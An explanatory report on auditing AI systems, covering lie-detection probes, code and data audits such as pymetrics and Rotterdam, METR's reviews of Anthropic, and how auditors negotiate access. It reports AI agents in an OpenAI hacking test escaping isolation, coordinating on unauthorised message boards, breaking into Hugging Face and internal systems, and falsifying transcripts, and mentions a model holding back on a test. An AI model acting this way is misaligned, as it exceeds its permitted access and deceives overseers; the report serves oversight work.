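The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the transcripts, their AUROC averaged 0.67 on these lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on. In one of the new kinds, a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. On those lies, the probes for Meta's Llama and for Mistral's model did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47. More transcripts often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly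 worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds. The probes had probably learned to detect signs that a model is following an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for another reason.

Even on familiar lies, a good detector raises many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies that include 100 lies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so fewer than one in six flagged replies are lies. An auditor can use such a detector to decide which replies to read first, but not to count a model's lies.

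The contour maps are optimistic because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by performance on the test data. Two of the three tasks used artificial data and tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input. The third used realistic models, but only four, and only one kind of audit. Goyal and colleagues varied access to scores and activations, but didn't let the auditor use gradients or fine-tune the audited model. Their finding that further layers add little therefore doesn't contradict the evidence from fine-tuning.

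### Claims that justify asking for internals

Auditors have the best reason to ask for access to a model's internals when they need to check a claim that the model lacks an ability or that its developer has removed one. If the vendor says its assistant has no hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks, the auditor should ask to fine-tune it on each relevant test, with filters off. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the training can run on the vendor's computers. The request should not be controversial if the weights are publicly available, since anyone could already fine-tune the model.

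Attacks that use gradients or alter activations are a useful addition to human attackers for testing the claim that the assistant refuses every request about nerve agents. An attack that works only when the auditor alters activations doesn't refute the claim, but it is a warning that an untried prompt might get the assistant to comply.

An auditor can also justify asking for activations to check claims about honesty and hidden goals, but shouldn't promise much from examining them. A suspicious pattern gives the auditor something to investigate with further queries or in the training data, and a clean result covers only the kinds of deception the tools can recognise. Theorists have proved that whoever trains a model can plant some flaws that no feasible examination of its weights would reveal.

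An auditor checking the vendor's claim about the error gap is justified in asking for access to the model's internals only if they suspect that the vendor is faking responses or want to find the cause of a gap.

A developer worried about losing its weights is more likely to accept a precise request. An auditor checking for lies might first ask for the last hidden layer's activations, and for other layers only if they improve detection on that model. The auditor should also negotiate enough time. The Institute's team had permission to fine-tune on every test, but ran out of time before it reached the test on which the second model was holding back.

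## Examining code, training data and company records

To check the vendor's claims about its training data and its release policy, an auditor has to go through the vendor's files and talk to its staff. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can see the data and methods can also trace a fault found in testing to a particular dataset or decision, instead of only reporting that the fault exists.

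### What source code can prove

An auditor can read source code to check whether a system follows the procedure its developer claims. For example, a vendor might state that its hiring tool never receives a date of birth, rejects applicants who score below 0.6 and filters out duplicate applications. Each of these takes a few lines of code, which the auditor can look for.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. The paper disagrees with the many legal scholars who wanted governments and companies to publish their code so that outsiders could judge automated decisions.

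Reading source code is insufficient partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in publicly available code, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it. A program's behaviour also depends on other software, its settings and sometimes the time of day, none of which appear in its code. Nor can a reader tell whether the published code produced a particular decision. Even if it did, an official running a lottery could have rerun a fair program until a friend won.

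Disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can design its software from the start to supply other evidence. The agency can use cryptographic methods to prove that it fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and then applied it to everyone, while keeping the rule secret. Secrecy matters to a tax office that doesn't want cheats to learn what triggers an inspection. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity" and accept that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one.

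The case against relying on code alone is even stronger for systems that learn. Kroll and colleagues note that such a system's code, like that of the toy hiring model, contains the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that Kroll and colleagues' own remedy has a similar weakness, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. A vendor could prove that it applied one rule to every applicant even if the tool had learned that rule from an employer who favoured recent graduates.

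Code can still be useful evidence even when it isn't sufficient. Reviewers of Sequoia's voting machines found serious faults by reading the code because programmers had written the faults into it. AI products also contain ordinary code, including the filters around a model and the program that tests it before release. The code may be the best evidence for a claim about one of those parts.

### Pymetrics: a claim about procedure

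The start-up pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants by having them play 12 short games. For each client, it trained a model on the games of the client's own employees, and it claimed to release only models that met the four-fifths rule for sex, race and ethnicity. In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University checked this claim using the company's source code. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, list the five questions they investigated:

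- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups?
- Did the models use applicants' sex or race as an input?
- Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the tests?
- Did the company guard against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Did the way it prepared its data hide any bias?

The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal documents and eight notebooks, files that combine code with a record of what it produced. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from real client projects, one of them with its data. The auditors worked on a virtual computer that the company supplied. At the end, they watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the company used the process they had examined.

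The auditors settled the first two questions in the company's favour by examining the code. For the third, they invented employee data, such as data with too many white men. The software either found a model that passed the test or found none.

The auditors could not answer the fourth question from the code alone, because nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading a model without testing it. Instead, the employee had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second employee had to review it. The auditors judged this safeguard reasonable.

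The auditors needed data to answer the fifth question, because the code alone could not show whether pymetrics' way of handling missing measurements did any harm. About a quarter of the 10,786 players in the test data had at least one missing measurement, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, a common technique. Black players tended to have more gaps, and the groups played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors compared seven ways of filling gaps and found that the median distorted the data most. When they retested the company's model on data prepared in the other six ways, it still met the four-fifths rule, even at stricter cut-offs than pymetrics normally used.

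Pymetrics passed, but the audit was narrow. The company and the auditors had agreed beforehand that the audit would not question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, or examine combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also left out age, customised versions of the software, and whether the games predict job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too, so passing doesn't show an employer that the games are worth using. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that using the rule may put legal compliance ahead of the interests of job seekers, who may care more about whether the tool is equally accurate for every group.

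The auditors also couldn't establish whether the past players in the test data resembled future applicants. They took some comfort from the company's practice of retesting models after release, but they had not audited it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed account by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, so it won't reassure readers who suspect that the company had too much say.

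In the audit's defence, its narrow question made a definite answer possible, and the auditors published a list of what they excluded. The larger risk is that a buyer will hear that pymetrics passed an audit and never read the list.

### What training data can prove

An auditor can first learn where the training data came from by examining the files and the records of their sources. The auditor can then check the training logs to see whether the vendor used any other data.

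The auditor can also check the labels, which are the answers the model learned from. A hiring tool's labels may record who was hired, which reflects the employer's past preferences, when the buyer wants to know who would be good at the job. The auditor can ask experts to relabel a few hundred records without seeing the original labels, then count the disagreements.

An auditor who knows the makeup of the full population can easily spot groups that are missing or underrepresented in the training data. If 20 per cent of a customer's applicants are over 50 but only 2 per cent of the training records are, the model has had few examples of people over 50 to learn from. That is a reason to expect errors, but the auditor still has to run the model to see how it treats older applicants.

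Auditors can also use the training data to detect inflated test scores. A model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the auditor finds 200 of them in the training data. The model gets 95 per cent of those right and 60 per cent of the rest. Its published score is 67 per cent, but 60 per cent is the better guide to how it will do on new questions. Searching for identical runs of words finds copied questions but misses most of the reworded ones, so the true overlap may be larger.

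### Rotterdam: code, model and data together

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated a risk score from 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the code, the model and most of the training data, each of which revealed something the others did not. It published its findings in March 2023.

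The code, which came first, included a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. An auditor with only the code might have concluded that Rotterdam had tested its model for bias. But the city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Other internal documents showed that the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection.

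With the model file, the reporters could measure how each characteristic affected the score, which the code did not show because the model had learned it. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made them 2.22 times as likely to be placed there. When the reporters changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

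Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The reporters then found the data in the source code of the web page that displayed the charts. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) calls this a stroke of luck. Age affected the risk score more than anything else, and young people scored highest, but the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

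Internal documents showed another distortion in the training data. About half the people in it had broken the rules in some way, compared with 21 per cent of recipients whom the city picked at random. The data partly reflected whom the city had suspected, because some people were included after anonymous tips or investigations of groups such as young men in one neighbourhood.

The reporters never got the labels, which would have shown who in the data had broken the rules. Without the labels, they could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on this kind of information. The labels covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud, so even a perfectly accurate model would have sent investigators after people who had only filled in a form wrongly.

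The findings apply to the model of 2020 and 2021, because Rotterdam retrained it every year. The city accepted the findings overall and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of the WIRED story.

### What company records can prove

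| Material | What it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Which data and settings went into which version of the model, and when | What the model learned; training that nobody logged |
| Internal test results | What the developer knew before release, and whether its published figures match | Whether the tests were hard enough; results that staff left out |
| Incident records | Failures that staff noticed, and what the company did about them | Failures that nobody noticed or wrote down |
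| Decision records | Who approved a release, when, and on what stated evidence | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures; where to find missing records | Facts the employee doesn't know or won't reveal |

An empty incident log is especially hard to interpret because the company may have had no failures or may not have looked for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a log can be empty by accident. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking dangerous requests and had also turned off logging. An auditor who read the filter logs would have found no dangerous requests from these people.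 The lack of alerts would have been a warning sign only to someone who knew how many exchanges there had been.

### Checking that records are complete and genuine

An auditor can test the records by tracing entries in a summary back to their sources to check that they are genuine, and by tracing items in the sources to the summary to check that none are missing.

Suppose the vendor hands over a register of 1,200 internal tests. The auditor picks 60 entries at random and asks for the raw output behind each one. For 57 of them, the recalculated score matches the register. Two scores are different, and one file can't be found. The best estimate is that 5 per cent of the register, or about 60 entries, is unreliable. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 14 per cent, or about 12 to 170 entries.

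This check cannot find tests that the vendor left out of the register. To find them, the auditor uses a separate source, such as the log of jobs run on the vendor's computers. The log lists 1,500 tests, so 300 are missing from the register. The auditor picks 40 of the 300 at random and finds that 30 had crashed, which is a good reason to leave them out. The other ten had finished, with worse results than those the vendor published. If the same proportion holds for all 300, the vendor left out about 75 such results, with a confidence interval of roughly 40 to 120.

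The auditor should also repeat some of the tests. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the scores needn't match exactly. If a test has 400 questions and the model gets about 80 per cent right, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 5.5 points between two runs. If the recorded score is 82, a repeat score of 79 is close enough, but a score of 70 is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a gap may be due to changed settings or a new version of the model, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before suspecting fraud.

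A sample of 60 will probably miss a handful of false entries, so the auditor should also check every result that the vendor relied on when it decided to release the product. The auditor, rather than the vendor, should draw the sample. In the pymetrics audit, the company drew the random sample of five client notebooks, and the auditors had to assume that it did so honestly.

Interviews are a further check if the auditor holds them before showing anyone the documents. The auditor might ask a tester how long the last round of testing took and who saw the results, then compare the answers with the dates and names on file. Records from outside the company are harder to fake, as the invoices from PIP's silicone suppliers would have been. Logs are weaker evidence because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, they are ordinary files that anyone with access can rewrite. They are more reliable if the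 company sends them straight to a separate system that few people can access. Cryptographic proofs of which data went into a model would be stronger still.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR used several of these checks in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. It read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's tests of its models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an internal decision about how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to hide an ability and had not penalised it for writing about deception in its reasoning text. A model penalised in this way might learn to leave such thoughts out, so their absence would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

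Anthropic first answered that the training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been wrong without being dishonest, so an auditor should ask for the evidence behind an answer even when the developer seems trustworthy.

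METR also asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare those answers with what employees believed. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview can't establish what employees across the company believed. METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which it could not verify. Effective compute measures how much computing power went into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

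In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) says it again read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

METR's later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research shows how an outside reviewer can find errors in a company's summary of its evidence. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first given some other answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was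 15 employees who thought the model fell short and one who had not said.

The survey had worse problems than the miscount. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so corrections were more likely to lower the apparent risk than raise it. METR could identify these faults because it had the list of survey questions. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't check whether the employees had changed their minds freely, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them.

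METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

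## Agreeing access with a reluctant developer

Some laws require developers to give access to their systems, but most auditors have to negotiate for it. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's survey questions only because Anthropic chose to share them. A developer's reasons for refusing often apply to only one form of access, so an auditor who understands those reasons can propose another.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, sets out the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on how its members work with outsiders. The Forum says outsiders can confirm a developer's tests, try different methods or add expertise, but should get "only the minimum information necessary" and must first show that they can keep it safe. Withholding secrets that have no bearing on the claim being checked is sensible. But a developer that decides alone what is necessary may leave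 out evidence that an outsider would have asked for, even without meaning to.

### Reasons for refusing

Trade secrets are worth protecting, since competitors could learn a lot from how a developer trained a model and how much computing power it used. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists such information as something the company can't make public. Anthropic's solution, like pymetrics' with its source code, is to show it to outsiders, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control what auditors copy and publish, but a weak reason to deny them access. Secrets are harder to protect when evaluators such as METR work with several competing developers, because their staff will remember what they learned at one company when they work with another. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November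 2026, may help, since they cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Developers also fear that someone will steal the weights from an auditor, and outside evaluators do make security mistakes. OpenAI has described a hacking test in which a set-up error connected its models to the public internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, which a model broke into. Nobody stole any weights, and OpenAI has also lost control of agents on its own computers, but every extra copy of the weights needs guarding. The risk of theft justifies refusing to hand over a copy, but not refusing white-box access on the developer's own computers.

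The auditor also has secrets to protect, especially its private test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most research on access overlooks this need. Testing through an interface shows the developer the auditor's questions, but if the developer hands over the weights instead, the auditor gets the model. MINT Research describes a joint report on avoiding both disclosures, *Double Blind Evals*, whose 30 authors include people from AVERI and Google.

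A developer has a sound reason to withhold raw records that contain personal data, such as customers' chats or job applications, but the auditor often needs only totals. An auditor of the hiring tool could write a program that counts the older and younger applicants and the rejections in each group. The vendor would run it and send back four numbers. The same approach works for some questions about training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run an AI classifier over the data to count, for example, how often a model misbehaved in a similar way during training.

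Developers have good reason to fear that an audit will expose them to legal liability. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then didn't publish them, probably because they understood this risk. Limiting the auditor's access doesn't remove the fear, because the developer is worried about what the audit will find. An agreement can give the developer time to fix a fault before the results are published, but a buyer should be wary of a vendor that refuses an audit because it fears liability.

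Auditors face legal risks too. In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warned that only a small group of researchers chosen by the companies had legal authorisation to test deployed models. Even in their security research policies, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A developer would give up little by promising in writing not to sue an auditor who keeps to the agreed methods.

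Audits can be slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do such work well. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that could pay for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI can afford this, but a start-up with one hiring tool probably can't, and would do better to agree on a narrow audit like the one at pymetrics.

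Finally, a published finding can help people misuse a system, for example by describing a filter in enough detail to help them get past it. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by redacting the details or delaying publication until the developer has fixed the weakness. Developers may also worry that rivals and journalists will quote a finding out of context. This will sometimes happen, so the report needs careful writing, but the risk doesn't justify refusing the audit.

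### Arrangements from least to most open

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of access to give developers and auditors common terms. Its levels run from minimal access through the state of the art to more innovative arrangements. They are based on public information, so companies may give more or less access than the taxonomy suggests. Charnock and colleagues argue that technical tools and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably address the main risks of wider access.

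In practice, auditors and developers can choose among five arrangements, which differ in how much the auditor can examine without asking first.

A developer can give the auditor an interface with extra permissions. The auditor queries the model from outside, as a customer would, but with filters off, the raw reasoning text visible or a higher limit on queries. An audit may be impossible without these permissions. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues were using a model to study records of hacking, and filters against cyberattacks at first interfered with their work. OpenAI gave them a version without those filters, and over three visits raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute.

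**Queries run by the developer.** The auditor writes a query or a program, and the developer runs it and returns the result. This can cover data that the auditor isn't allowed to see, but the auditor must know what to ask and must trust the developer to run the program as written. To rely less on trust, the auditor can ask to see a few of the underlying records, chosen at random and with the names removed.

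The auditor can browse the agreed material in a secure room on the developer's premises but can't take it away, as in the review of Sequoia's voting machines. A drawback is that questions come up during the writing, after the auditor has left. Wijk and colleagues had to publish one passage of an agent's reasoning without being sure which agent had produced it, because they had lost track and were no longer at OpenAI's offices.

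A developer can let a few named members of the auditor's staff read confidential documents and question its employees under non-disclosure terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report. The terms need an exception for the findings, or the auditor may learn of a serious fault and be unable to report it.

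**Evaluators embedded in the company.** Outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, with employee-like access to its systems, documents and staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that this allows deeper audits under stronger security, since the material stays with the developer. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of something that tests of the finished model could not have caught.

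### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

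On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

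OpenAI also limited the report to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The report therefore couldn't cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, or their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

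The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice.

| Visit | Material from OpenAI | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had chosen them | How agents reasoned about ethics, and the main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
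| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, making about 1,300 in all | How large joint projects developed, and who wrote and read most messages |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. The 1,196 transcripts came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Once these were added, the investigators took a new sample of 100 messages of all kinds and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

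The new material changed the findings as well as filling gaps. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the work. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. The final report concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts, including The Decoder's, said that they had broken in to steal the answers.

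On 3 August, the investigators asked OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the data would take too long. It assembled the data after the investigators showed how much was missing. An auditor who can measure what a sample leaves out has a much stronger case for more data than one who only suspects a gap.

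The investigators' access remained limited to the end. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the model in similar situations, which METR considers part of a thorough investigation. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but had to request each dataset and couldn't look through OpenAI's systems.

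OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. As a safeguard, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR had included the same kind of statement in its earlier report on four developers. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they can learn from such a statement whether the investigators think it matters.

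Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5 per cent of the agents. It wrote well over a thousand pages. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing, which could make deception look more innocent. The investigators spot-checked its work and caught no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any. They believed a careful person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but nobody could have read so much in six days.

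Jackson and Ford object that three people had six days to examine an incident of this size, and that OpenAI chose those people and decided what they saw. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra argued that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to invite investigators or share data.

The investigators nevertheless described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. They knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they admitted that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

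The critics are right that OpenAI was in control. It allowed more than it had first agreed to, including four extra days and a check that exposed the weakness of its own selection, but these were its decisions, and a less cooperative company could have ended the work after two days. OpenAI also published its own account of the incident on the same day as the investigators' account. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims.

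### The offers of September 2026

Two weeks after the report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 18 September, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

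- Developers don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on the findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators may publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and may speak directly to the board. The developer may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
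- Developers don't retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories run organisations that want to do this work, so they have an interest in wide access. Still, the August investigation supports their case. OpenAI's right to redact anything non-public was far broader than the letter would allow, and the investigators had to wait until mid-August for most of the transcripts, which an employee investigating the incident wouldn't have had to do.

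Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals.

The terms at OpenAI are narrower than Altman's offer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of its models' behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be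 enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

Both judgements seem fair. Four months is a great improvement on six days, and Apollo Research won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to see where the access fell short. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if the developer ignores their findings when making decisions. Apollo Research's pilot won't finish before March 2027, so it is too early to know how OpenAI will respond to an unwelcome result.

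### Terms to settle before work starts

An auditor has the most bargaining power before signing, when the developer still wants the audit to happen. The written agreement should settle these points:

1. **Questions.** Which claims will the auditor check, and which related questions are out of scope? The auditor should be free to publish both lists.
2. **Dates.** What period does the audit cover, who chose it, and can the auditor follow evidence outside it?
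3. **Data.** Who selects the records, by what rule, and what separate source can the auditor check them against?
4. **Models.** Which versions may the auditor run or fine-tune, with which filters off and at what query limits? The developer should preserve any model involved in an incident so that the auditor can test it under supervision.
5. **Place.** Where will the work happen, what notes may leave the building, and can the auditor return to check facts while writing?
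6. **Staff.** Whom may the auditor interview, and can they talk without a manager present?
7. **Analysis.** If AI has to read the records, which model will do it? A model that took part in the events is a poor choice if there is an alternative.
8. **Time.** How many days does the auditor have, and does the deadline move if the data arrive late?
9. **Confidentiality.** What must each side keep secret, for how long, and how will the developer avoid seeing or training on the auditor's private tests?
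10. **Publication.** On what grounds may the developer redact, when do the redactions expire, and who settles disputes? The auditor should be able to say that a redaction exists and whether it affects the conclusions.
11. **Urgent findings.** Whom does the auditor tell about an immediate danger, and how soon may they go to the board or the authorities?
12. **Protection.** Does the developer promise not to sue over agreed methods or unwelcome conclusions?
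13. **Costs.** Who pays for the auditor's time and computing power, and can the developer stop paying if it dislikes the findings?

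## Using the law to obtain access

The investigators at OpenAI saw what the company agreed to show them. A legal right of access removes the need for the company's agreement, but nearly every such right is limited to a particular official or approved body and a particular purpose. An employer who hires an auditor to examine a vendor's tool usually can't use any of these rights and has to write access into the purchase contract.

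### Products covered by the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies can demand access to some high-risk systems before sale, and national authorities can demand it once the systems are on the market. Notified bodies mostly review biometric systems, because providers of other stand-alone systems assess their own.

A notified body begins with the provider's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* also gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can get the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. It can also enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems.

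This order suits most claims about a face recognition system. A notified body that suspects more errors on darker skin can count the darker-skinned faces in the training data, then test the system on several thousand new faces. The order works less well for a provider's claim that the system cannot infer a person's ethnicity. Testing that claim may require a probe trained on the model's activations, and the notified body would have to exhaust the documents and ordinary tests first.

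The duty to run tests improves on the law in the PIP case, under which TÜV Rheinland could test implants but had no general duty to. However, the notified body itself decides whether the provider's tests are satisfactory, and the provider chooses the notified body.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, will matter more for the hiring tool. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the provider's documentation and datasets, again as far as their task requires. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

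Article 74 of the EU AI Act does not mention a model's weights, which is where a learned penalty for age would be. An authority may not need them. The Act extends to AI an older EU regulation on product checks, which lets authorities buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. A vendor that doesn't know who is testing its tool can't give the tester special treatment. For checking a claim about the error gap between older and younger applicants, an undercover purchase and the training data would probably be more useful than the code.

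Authorities have had little chance to use either power, because the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Once those requirements apply, a rejected applicant will be able to complain to the authority but not demand the data. If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, it can hand over its own fine-tuning data but probably doesn't have the data used to train that model.

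### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

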